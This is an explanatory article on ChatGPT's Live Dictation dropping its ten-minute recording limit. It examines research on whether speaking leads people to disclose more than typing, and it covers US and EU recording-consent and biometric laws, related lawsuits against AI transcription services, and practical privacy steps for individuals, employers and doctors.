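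Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, handles dictation audio much as OpenAI handles audio in Record mode. In *What personal data is collected when using dictation*, which covers personal accounts on Claude's mobile apps, Anthropic promises to delete the recording after transcribing it. It doesn't train on the user's voice, but it may train on the text if the user has allowed this.

Showing text live doesn't require storing the audio long-term. Anthropic describes a version of Claude's dictation in which words appear as the person talks. The audio goes to Anthropic's transcription service, an outside speech-to-text company produces the transcript, and Anthropic doesn't keep the audio afterwards. OpenAI could presumably do the same with Live Dictation, so it appears to keep the recordings by choice. The drawback of Anthropic's arrangement is that another company handles the audio, however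 briefly.

People who want to speak to ChatGPT without giving OpenAI a recording can use the microphone on their phone's keyboard instead of the one in ChatGPT's message box. ChatGPT then receives the words as typed text. Apple, Google or another keyboard provider may process the speech on the phone or on its own servers, depending on the device, language and settings, so users may want to check the keyboard's privacy settings first. OpenAI's usual rules for text apply once the user sends the message.

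## Whether speaking without a time limit makes people reveal more

The day after OpenAI announced Live Dictation, Wright warned in Gizmodo, a technology news site, that the update could lead people to tell ChatGPT too much about themselves. Laid out as steps, his argument is:

1. People are less guarded when they speak than when they type.
2. The ten-minute limit used to hold them back.
3. Without it, they will reveal more, especially if they use ChatGPT in place of a therapist.
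4. OpenAI will therefore have more data for training its models.

Wright writes only that the update "could conceivably" encourage oversharing and that people tend to be "slightly more open" when they speak. His argument assumes that the limit held people back, since removing it would otherwise change nothing, but he never says so outright. He relies partly on his own experience. He speaks to chatbots much more often than he types, and he finds that typing makes him consider what he is sharing, while speaking tends to make him ramble.

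### OpenAI's best man video

OpenAI promoted the feature with a short video on X. In it, Wright says, an actor rambles about his relationship with a close friend, then asks ChatGPT to organise it all into bullet points for a best man speech. To Wright, this suggests that OpenAI wants people to talk in this unfiltered way.

The video shows that OpenAI is willing to promote long, loosely organised speech about private life. It is weaker evidence that the company wants the private details, because a best man speech needs some whether the request is typed or spoken. But someone typing would probably choose two or three stories before starting, whereas someone talking may go through a dozen, including a few that are unsuitable for a wedding.

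Much of what a speaker reveals is also about other people. If the speaker mentions a friend's last break-up, the friend has no say in whether OpenAI receives the story, and the friend's own ChatGPT settings don't apply to what someone else dictates.

### The Jabra study

Wright cites a 2025 study by the audio company Jabra and the London School of Economics as evidence that people are more open when they speak. The original report, Jabra's *Beyond the keyboard*, describes 171 knowledge workers aged 18 to 70 who used generative AI by voice or text for creative and persuasive tasks. Their trust in AI was 33% higher with voice.

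The report doesn't give the scale behind that figure, the level of trust among people who typed, or a test of whether the difference could be due to chance. On a seven-point scale, a rise from 3 to 4 would be a 33% increase, but so would a rise from 1.5 to 2, which would still leave trust very low.

Jabra also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells headsets, predicts in the same report that speaking to AI will be mainstream by 2028, and advises employers to provide professional-grade audio equipment. Michael Muthukrishna, a professor of economic psychology at LSE, led the research, which counts in its favour, but the numbers are still missing. Some of the findings favour typing. Only 14% of participants preferred voice to typing, and on certain tasks voice scored 5.5 out of 10, against 6.9 for typing. Jabra reports a significance test for that result but not for the trust result.

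Even a well-documented rise in trust would not show that people revealed more. Jabra defines trust as how comfortable and confident participants felt in the interaction, and does not list disclosure among its measures. Someone may trust ChatGPT to write a good summary without mentioning their divorce, or distrust OpenAI and still tell ChatGPT everything because they need advice late at night.

Some of Jabra's participants were warier of speaking. One did not trust AI with their voice and feared the data could count against them at work. Another was more careful about what they said aloud in an open-plan office because colleagues could hear.

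### Experiments on speaking and typing

The best support for Wright's view comes from Schroeder and Schroeder's *Trusting in Machines* (2018). The researchers recruited 304 adults on a street corner outside a Californian university and randomly assigned them to talk or type to Cleverbot, a chatbot app. Everyone asked it the same four questions, such as "What's the meaning of life?" The researchers then said they were trying to turn Cleverbot into a personal assistant, and asked which of 12 items each person would let it use, including their location, email, home address and credit card number. People who had talked agreed to 6.45 items on average, compared with 5.53 for those who had typed.

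That difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is modest compared with how much answers varied from person to person. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen talker would have agreed to more items than a randomly chosen typist about 59% of the time. Participants also only indicated what they would share, without actually disclosing information such as a credit card number.

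Schroeder and Schroeder suspect that speaking weakens self-control, which is close to how Wright describes his own habits. They cite earlier experiments in which people choosing between options such as an apple and a sweet tended to pick the more indulgent one when they said their choice aloud rather than pointing or pressing a button. They also offer other explanations, including that talking feels more sociable.

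Talkers and typists gave similar answers when asked how much they trusted Cleverbot with private information. People who trusted it more tended to agree to more items, but speaking increased willingness to share without increasing stated trust. That is a good reason not to treat Jabra's trust figure as a measure of openness.

A larger experiment on actual answers had the opposite result. In *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones*, Schober, Conrad and colleagues (2015) asked 634 iPhone users 32 questions from American social surveys, randomly assigning them to answer by voice or text message. Fifteen of the questions were on subjects people might find embarrassing, such as their number of sexual partners or whether they had ever used marijuana. People disclosed more sensitive information by text, whether the interviewer was a person or an automated system.

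Texting gives people time to get used to the idea of answering, and they don't hear an interviewer react. However, Schober and colleagues had participants reply with a single letter or a number. That is very different from composing a long message about one's private life, so the result applies only loosely to dictation.

In the largest of these experiments, which used ChatGPT itself, people again disclosed more when they typed. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team assigned each person to text or to one of two spoken versions. An AI model then rated how much information, and how many thoughts and feelings, people disclosed. The text group scored higher than both voice groups, and its members also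 shared problems and sought support more often.

Fang and colleagues suggest that typing feels more private, especially in public places. In text, the chatbot also disclosed about as much as the user did, so each may have encouraged the other to reveal more. That could not happen during a dictation, when ChatGPT is silent. The analysis was exploratory, and it rated how revealing the conversations were, not how much people disclosed in total. The voice groups spent 28% to 42% longer with ChatGPT each day, so they may have revealed as much overall as the text group.

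ChatGPT's silence during dictation doesn't necessarily make people hold back. In *Personally speaking*, a study of voice assistants, people told the assistant personal information even though it gave them few social cues and shared little in return.

A small Japanese study comes closer to dictation, because participants spoke alone and received a reply only after sending their message. Norihama, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Input Modalities and Visual Feedback Designs in Mobile Expressive Writing*, asked 28 people to describe something stressful every day, using voice messages for about a week and a phone keyboard for about a week. Spoken entries averaged 63.6 Japanese characters and typed ones 65.2, with no significant difference in length or in the use of emotional words.

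With only 28 participants, Norihama and colleagues could easily have missed a small effect. But if most people said far more than they would type, the spoken entries should have been noticeably longer. Of the 28 participants, 21 preferred typing, partly for privacy and partly because they could organise their thoughts on the screen. One participant had to wait until nobody was around before speaking, and then sometimes didn't know what to say.

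Speaking may also make people more honest without making them admit to more bad habits. Grau, Zierau and Blohm (2026), in *The Impact Of Voice Interfaces On Strategic Misreporting During Self-Disclosure*, asked 155 people about their health habits. Those who spoke gave less flattering accounts of their good habits than those who typed. The two groups did not differ significantly in what they reported about their bad habits, although a further analysis suggested that people who feel less in control when speaking may admit to more.

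These results fit the American Marketing Association's *Do We Reveal More or Less About Ourselves* (2022), which argues that speaking to technology can increase or decrease what people choose to disclose. Wright's claim about speaking therefore holds only in some situations. One likely reason is fear of being overheard. Someone alone in a parked car has less reason to hold back than the participants who were worried about their colleagues.

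The same researchers point out that speech also reveals things people don't choose to share, through tone of voice and background sound. This applies to dictation even when people say exactly what they would have typed, because the recording that OpenAI keeps may reveal that the speaker has been crying or that a baby is in the room.

### People who use ChatGPT in place of a therapist

Wright worries most about people who already have an unhealthy relationship with ChatGPT, and averages from general volunteers may not apply to them. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, but the heaviest user averaged almost 28. A heavy user who is upset and alone at home doesn't have to worry about being overheard and could well talk for half an hour without stopping.

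Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the trial, even after adjusting for how they felt at the start. Participants chose how long to talk beyond a five-minute minimum, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the other way round. The finding is still a reason for concern about very long sessions, apart from any concern about training data.

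It isn't clear that speaking helps more than typing for people who use ChatGPT to work through their feelings. In the study by Norihama and colleagues, typing and voice messages both eased stress very slightly right after an entry. Looking back at the end of the study, participants rated typing as more helpful, at 3.2 out of 5 versus 2.6 for voice messages. Someone who uses ChatGPT this way could try typing for a week to see whether it helps as much.

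### What the ten-minute limit did

The old ten-minute limit applied to each recording, so anyone who reached it could start another. Typed messages had no time limit. People could already give ChatGPT long personal accounts before November 2026, though it was somewhat inconvenient.

The 10-minute limit might have shortened long accounts, but it left plenty of time for a serious disclosure. "I was diagnosed with epilepsy in March and haven't told my employer" takes about five seconds to say.

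At most, the ten-minute limit forced speakers to stop, wait and look at a transcript, and some will have decided at that point that they had said enough. Removing the limit could lead people to reveal more if they become more open the longer they talk, which is plausible. None of the experiments above compared recordings with and without a time limit, so they can't show how large the effect is.

It would help to know how many dictations used to reach ten minutes. OpenAI's combined user figure for Voice and Dictation doesn't include recording length, and the forum complaints about lost recordings show only that some people did dictate for that long. The spoken entries in the Japanese study were equivalent to roughly 25 to 32 English words, or less than 15 seconds of speech. In the ChatGPT trial, the more talkative voice group averaged about six minutes a day, but that was spoken conversation,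 and participants were instructed to do at least five.

Suppose that dictations averaged one minute, that one in 100 reached the ten-minute limit, and that each of those would now run five minutes longer. For every 100 minutes of speech OpenAI used to receive, it would now receive 105. The true increase would be smaller, because some people who reached the limit used to continue in a second recording. These numbers are guesses, but they show how removing the limit could matter a great deal to a few people and barely change the total.

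### How many more words speech produces

Speaking is much faster than typing on a phone. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages* (2016), people entered English messages at 153 words a minute by speech, 2.93 times their speed of about 52 words a minute on a phone keyboard.

| Time spent | Words by speech | Words by phone keyboard |
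|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 153 | 52 |
| 10 minutes | 1,530 | 520 |
| 30 minutes | 4,590 | 1,560 |

Someone typing on a phone would need almost half an hour to match what a speaker can say in ten minutes. The real gap is probably smaller, because participants were copying messages and didn't have to decide what to say. Many people also type faster on a computer than on a phone.

Some of the extra words carry no information. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) compared clean written and casual spoken versions of 80 requests. The spoken versions, which included fillers such as "um" and "you know", were about 23% longer. At that rate, 1,530 spoken words would contain about as much information as 1,240 written ones, which is still more than twice what someone could type on a phone in ten minutes.

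But people don't always say more just because speaking is faster. The Japanese participants' spoken and typed entries were about the same length, although they could have said far more in the time they spent typing. They seem to have stopped once they had described the problem. A person asking ChatGPT for a recipe will do the same, but someone telling the story of a marriage has no natural place to stop.

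More words give OpenAI more to train on if the user has left text training on, which is the default on most personal accounts. Wright's description of the limit's removal as a possible goldmine of training data seems too strong, because OpenAI could already use the text of shorter dictations and typed messages from the same accounts. Any large increase would more likely come from people switching from typing to speaking, and live text may encourage that more than the longer recording time does.

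### The case for long dictation

People who find typing slow or painful may not send a long message at all if they can't dictate it. Someone with severe arthritis who types ten words a minute would need an hour to type a 600-word letter to a landlord, but could dictate it in about four minutes at the speed measured in 2016. Advice to type anything personal is not much use to them, or to someone with dyslexia who can explain a problem clearly aloud but struggles to write it down.

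The 10-minute limit was also hardest on people who speak slowly. Someone who speaks 60 words a minute because of a stroke or a stammer could record only 600 words, while someone who speaks 153 words a minute could record 1,530. With the limit removed, both can keep recording until they have finished what they want to say.

Live text might even make people more careful. Participants in the Japanese study liked typing partly because they could see and revise what they had written, and Live Dictation offers some of that while people talk. Someone who sees their sister's full name and illness on the screen may decide to say less about her. But people who hide the live text or look away while they talk won't get this benefit.

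Not everyone revises a transcript when they have the chance. In *Say What?* (2026), 919 programming students could type or speak their instructions to an AI model. On two of the three problems, students who submitted a spoken prompt without editing it were less likely to succeed on the first attempt than those who typed. Students who edited the transcript first did as well as those who typed. The study measured whether the resulting code worked, so it is only indirect evidence about privacy, and the students who edited may have been more careful anyway. Still, it suggests that editing a transcript before sending it is worthwhile.

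Revealing more can also be a reasonable choice. ChatGPT can't give useful advice about a dispute over a parent's care without knowing something about the parent and the family. An adult who understands that OpenAI will keep the recording and the text may decide that better advice is worth that. Wright's concern applies more strongly to someone who kept talking without ever making that decision.

### Keeping private details out of a long recording

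Deciding beforehand what to leave out is easier than judging each sentence while speaking. The best man in OpenAI's video, for example, could first take two minutes to go through what he might mention.

| What he might mention | Does the speech need it? | What he could say |
|---|---|---|
| The friend's full name | Not yet | "My friend", with the name added to the finished speech |
| How the couple met | Yes | The story, without surnames or workplaces |
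| The holiday when they missed the last ferry | Yes | The story, without dates or the name of the hotel |
| The friend's depression after losing his job | No | Nothing, or "He had a hard year and came through it" |

Leaving out the friend's name reduces what a stranger could learn from the text. But the chat belongs to the best man's account, so anyone who knows him could still guess who the friend is.

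The same preparation works for most personal subjects:

1. Write down in one line what ChatGPT should produce.
2. List the facts it needs for that.
3. List the names, diagnoses, addresses and account numbers to leave out, and keep the list in view.
4. Set a timer for five minutes.
5. Start by saying the request, and stop when the facts are covered, even if there is time left.
6. Read the transcript for anything that slipped through before sending it.

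The timer brings back the break, the one useful thing about the old limit, and lets the speaker choose how long to talk first. When it rings, they can read what they have said so far and decide whether ChatGPT needs more information.

Deleting a sentence from the transcript is a weaker safeguard than not saying it, because the sentence probably stays in the recording. People who can type without difficulty may therefore prefer to dictate the general story and type the one or two sensitive facts that ChatGPT needs. OpenAI will still receive those facts, but without a recording of the person saying them.

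Someone who mainly wants to talk a problem through can first speak into a voice recorder that doesn't upload its files. After half an hour of thinking aloud, they will probably have a clearer idea of what they want to ask, and can dictate a two-minute summary to ChatGPT.

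## How to dictate near other people and at work

Wright worries about what ChatGPT users reveal about themselves, but dictation can also record people who never chose to use ChatGPT. The microphone can pick up a colleague who stops to ask a question, a patient who adds a symptom, or a teenager who comes into the kitchen crying. A forgotten recording normally ended after ten minutes in the old version, but now it may run for an hour.

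Without the 10-minute limit, dictation can also serve as an improvised meeting recorder. A 45-minute meeting used to take at least five recordings, with gaps between them, but now one may be enough. However, dictation is a worse choice than Record mode for the other people in the meeting, because OpenAI keeps dictation audio longer.

On its help page for Record mode, OpenAI tells users to "always get the right consents before recording others" and makes them responsible for following local law. The recording screen also includes a reminder to ask first. The dictation help page doesn't include this advice, presumably because OpenAI expects only one person to speak, but it is just as sensible for dictation. A user can say, "I'm dictating to ChatGPT, and OpenAI will keep the recording. Is that all right?" and stop if anyone objects.

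### Recording laws in the United States

The federal Wiretap Act generally lets people record a conversation if they are taking part in it or if one participant has agreed. But one person's consent is not enough if the purpose of the recording is to commit a separate crime or civil wrong (Bleicher and Landis, 2026, *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*).

Some states are stricter. Section 632 of California's Penal Code requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation, and people recorded without it can sue for $5,000 per violation. Becker's Hospital Review's *Ambient AI lawsuit highlights importance of patient consent* counts 11 states that require everyone's consent. Other counts differ, partly because some states have different rules for phone calls and face-to-face conversations. Oregon, for example, is stricter about face-to-face conversations.

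Following the stricter law is safest for a call between two states. In 2006, the California Supreme Court applied California's rule to calls a company recorded in Georgia, because the clients were in California.

If the microphone picks up two colleagues talking to each other, the user's own consent doesn't count, because the user isn't part of their conversation. But an accidental recording is unlikely to break either the federal law or California's section 632, because both apply only to intentional recording. Section 632 also excludes conversations that people should expect others to overhear. The defence that the recording was accidental gets weaker if the user notices the conversation and leaves the microphone on.

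### European data-protection rules

In the European Union, a recording of an identifiable person is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 2 exempts individuals who use personal data for a "purely personal or household activity". A father who dictates a letter at home while his daughter talks in the background is probably exempt. OpenAI isn't, because the GDPR applies to companies that provide the tools for household use.

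EU data protection law's exemption for personal or household activities is narrow. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Ryneš* that it didn't cover a home security camera that also filmed a public footpath. It doesn't cover dictation for work either, even at home.

An employer covered by the GDPR needs a legal basis for the recording. Consent is one of six, but it is often weak at work because employees may not feel free to refuse. The employer also has to tell people what it collects and keep no more than it needs.

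National laws can be stricter than the GDPR. Section 201 of Germany's Criminal Code, for example, makes it an offence to record someone's private speech without permission, even if the GDPR's household exemption covers the recording.

### When a voice recording counts as biometric data

A voiceprint is a set of measurements that software can use to tell one speaker from another. Software can make one from an ordinary recording, but transcription only requires recognising the words. Loevy + Loevy, a law firm that represents people suing over voiceprints, acknowledges that some tools transcribe speech without creating a biometric identifier.

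The strictest American law is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act. Before collecting a voiceprint, a company must give written notice and get a written release. It must also publish a policy on how long it keeps the data. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* lists damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. At the lower figure, damages for 10,000 people come to $10 million, which helps explain why lawyers pursue these cases.

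A lawsuit against Meta has made it less clear what counts as a voiceprint. An Illinois woman alleges that the company collected hers when she used audio features on Facebook and Messenger. In *Delgado v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), the federal court for Northern California let part of the suit proceed after an early challenge. Meta later argued that it held only recordings and had never used them to identify her. In a ruling that became public in June 2026, Judge Susan Illston refused to end the case on that basis, holding that the law applies if Meta *could* identify the woman from her voice data. In July, she refused to let Meta appeal immediately, according to MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026).

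The GDPR's definition of biometric data depends on technical processing that allows or confirms a person's identification, and its stricter rules apply when the purpose is to identify someone. European regulators describe voice data as inherently biometric in their 2021 guidelines on voice assistants, but they also apply the stricter rules only when the purpose is identification.

| What the software does | Illinois | European Union |
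|---|---|---|
| Stores speech and turns it into text | Usually no voiceprint, but *Delgado* leaves room for dispute if the company could identify the speaker | Personal data, normally without the stricter biometric rules |
| Separates voices into "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2" | Open to dispute | Depends on whether the purpose is to identify people |
| Recognises the same person in different recordings | Probably a voiceprint | The stricter biometric rules apply |

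ChatGPT dictation appears to belong in the first row, since OpenAI has announced no speaker recognition for it. However, dictation recordings are linked to a user's account, and Judge Illston counted account links among the evidence that Meta could identify people. That reasoning seems to apply more to the account holder than to a bystander, whose voice is linked to someone else's account.

### Lawsuits over AI transcription services

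The most closely watched case concerns Otter.ai, whose assistant joins online meetings and takes notes. The original complaint, *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), was filed on 15 August 2025. The suit now combines several people's claims, which ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) describes. The plaintiffs allege that Otter recorded meetings without everyone's consent, made voiceprints to recognise speakers in later meetings, and trained its AI on the recordings. They also object that Otter's privacy policy leaves customers to get consent from the other participants.

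According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), Otter responded that it only provides a service for the account holder or host, and that nobody had suffered a concrete injury. In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee let the main wiretapping and voiceprint claims proceed. She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims, but the plaintiffs may revise them, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026).

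Many of these cases depend on whether the AI company is a tool, like a tape recorder its customer owns, or a third party listening in. Some California judges ask whether the company uses the conversations for its own purposes, while others ask only whether it could. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc*, the federal court for Northern California applied the second test to a company that takes phone orders for Domino's. Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) explains that the company's website and privacy policy supported the claim because they described learning from customers' calls.

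The table adds cases from Bleicher and Landis and from Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025).

| Service | Main claim | Defence | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otter.ai meeting notes | Recorded people without everyone's consent, made voiceprints and trained AI | It works for the host; no concrete injury | Main claims proceeding, August 2026 |
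| Granola meeting notes | Captures calls on a user's computer without a visible sign to others | None reported | New case, July 2026 |
| ConverseNow phone orders | Recorded a caller's order and payment details and used calls to improve its AI | It was an extension of Domino's | Judge refused to dismiss it, 2025 |
| Google's call-centre AI | Listened to calls between businesses and customers | It only supplied a tool and didn't train on the calls | Judge refused to dismiss it, February 2025 |
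| SoundHound's phone agent for Chipotle | Transcribed a call and kept the caller's details to improve its AI | None reported | Filed in a California state court |
| Google's Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet | Analysed private communications by default | No concrete harm | Judge dismissed it in July 2026; plaintiffs have revised it |

Companies have also won. In January 2026 a judge in Illinois dismissed a case over RingCentral's AI phone service, which transcribed calls to dental clinics. Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the complaint relied only on the federal Wiretap Act, not a stricter state law.

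Patients are suing over AI scribes, which record appointments and draft the doctor's notes. The following cases all involve a scribe made by Abridge. In a suit against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, a patient alleges that his appointment was recorded without his knowledge. KPBS (2025) reports a further allegation that Abridge falsely stated in medical charts that patients had consented. That case was still open in April 2026, when patients filed a similar one against Sutter Health and MemorialCare. In November, Van Alstin (2026) reported a suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*.

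These rulings show that a company may not get a case dismissed early by arguing that it only provides the software. They don't establish that any company broke the law, because judges assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true when deciding whether to dismiss a case at the start.

### How dictation differs from those services

Otter's assistant can join a meeting automatically, and a medical scribe is meant to record two people talking. ChatGPT dictation starts when a user presses a button to write a message, and normally only that user speaks. The user knows about the recording and has accepted OpenAI's terms. A case over ordinary solo dictation would therefore differ considerably from the Otter case.

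The difference shrinks when someone uses dictation to record a meeting. Like Granola, dictation takes sound from the user's microphone without joining the call as a visible participant, so the other people on the call depend on the user to tell them they are being recorded. They also can't control the user's training settings.

When a user accepts a company's terms, that protects the company more against claims by the user than against claims by bystanders. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that a judge dismissed a second voiceprint case because the user had agreed to Meta's data use when he signed up. A person at the next desk does not agree to OpenAI's data use just because a colleague has an account. Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* reports that a case over Meta's smart glasses now includes claims for people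 who never agreed to appear in the recordings.

None of the cases above is about ChatGPT dictation. But Dinzeo (2026) writes in *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law* that courts are considering similar privacy claims against ChatGPT and Grok, and that the Otter ruling offers early clues to how they might decide.

### Checks for an employer or professional

The order matters, because a problem at the first step can make the rest irrelevant.

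1. Check which account people use. Workplace and personal accounts have different training defaults, and a policy for the company workspace does nothing for an employee who dictates into a personal app.
2. Find out whether administrators can turn dictation off. OpenAI describes a workspace switch for Record mode but none for dictation, so turning off the first may leave the second available. The administrator should test this with an ordinary employee's account. If there is no switch, the company may be able to block the microphone for ChatGPT in its managed browsers, though that would also disable ChatGPT Voice there.
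3. Check which retention rules apply, and ask OpenAI whether the workspace's policy covers dictation audio as well as text.
4. Check whether confidentiality duties permit the recording at all. These may come from a client contract, a professional code or a law on health information. Consent from everyone in the room doesn't release a lawyer from a promise to a client who isn't there.

Retention also matters because recordings can become evidence. Corporate lawyers have begun removing AI notetakers before meetings start, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026). An employer that bans those tools should mention dictation in the same policy, or employees may reasonably assume ChatGPT's microphone is allowed.

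A total ban would be excessive for most offices. It would take a useful tool from people who find typing painful, and it would do little to stop employees from using their phones instead. A rule that allows solo dictation in a work account but forbids using it to record meetings would deal with most of the risk.

### A manager alone in an open office

A manager in San Francisco wants to dictate 20 minutes of notes for an employee's annual review. She uses the company's workspace, and no contract or policy forbids dictating the notes. She doesn't need anyone's consent to record her own voice.

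Picking up colleagues' chatter while dictating is a small legal risk, because colleagues can expect people at nearby desks to overhear them and the person dictating isn't trying to record them. Even in the class action against Otter.ai, several plaintiffs lost some claims because they hadn't adequately shown a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026).

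If a manager is dictating when a member of her team comes over and quietly asks for time off for medical treatment, she should stop the recording before he goes on rather than rely on editing the transcript afterwards. He probably regards the conversation as confidential.

The more likely harm is that colleagues overhear her criticising the employee. Dictating in a small meeting room prevents that and keeps other voices out of the recording. If she worked in Berlin, the GDPR would apply because the notes are for work, and the employee could generally ask the company for a copy of the personal data in them.

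### A doctor with a patient in the room

A doctor in Los Angeles wants to dictate his notes at the end of an appointment, while the patient is still there to correct him. He should first check which ChatGPT account he has, because HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, generally requires a medical practice to have a written agreement with any company that handles patient information for it. If he has only a personal account, he shouldn't dictate the notes there, even if the patient agrees. If the practice has a workspace and an agreement with OpenAI, he should confirm that the agreement covers dictation.

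A clinician needs the patient's consent if his dictation might also record her. Once she says "the left knee, not the right", the recording contains a confidential conversation, and California requires both of them to agree to being recorded. In a state that requires only one person's consent, his own would usually satisfy the recording law, but the patient would still have good reason to feel deceived if he didn't ask.

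A doctor should ask the patient before he turns on the microphone and explain that OpenAI will receive the recording. Abridge gives doctors a script for this, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*. If the patient says no, he can type his notes or dictate them after she leaves, so that only his voice is recorded. He should record her consent in the chart only if she gave it, given what the patient in the Sharp case alleges.

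Live Dictation left on for a whole appointment would record everything the patient said without marking who was speaking, and the practice would face the same questions about consent as the hospitals now in court. Becker's Hospital Review cites a study of 263 clinicians in which burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with an AI scribe, but the study tested tools made for appointments, so the result may not apply to Live Dictation.

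Extra care makes sense in mental-health appointments. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) describes concern among both patients and practitioners. A patient who agrees to a recording may not be able to get a copy later. AMA's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington judge compared exam-room audio to a doctor's handwritten notes and found that patients had no right to the audio. If the patient wants a record of the advice, the doctor can give her a written summary before she leaves.
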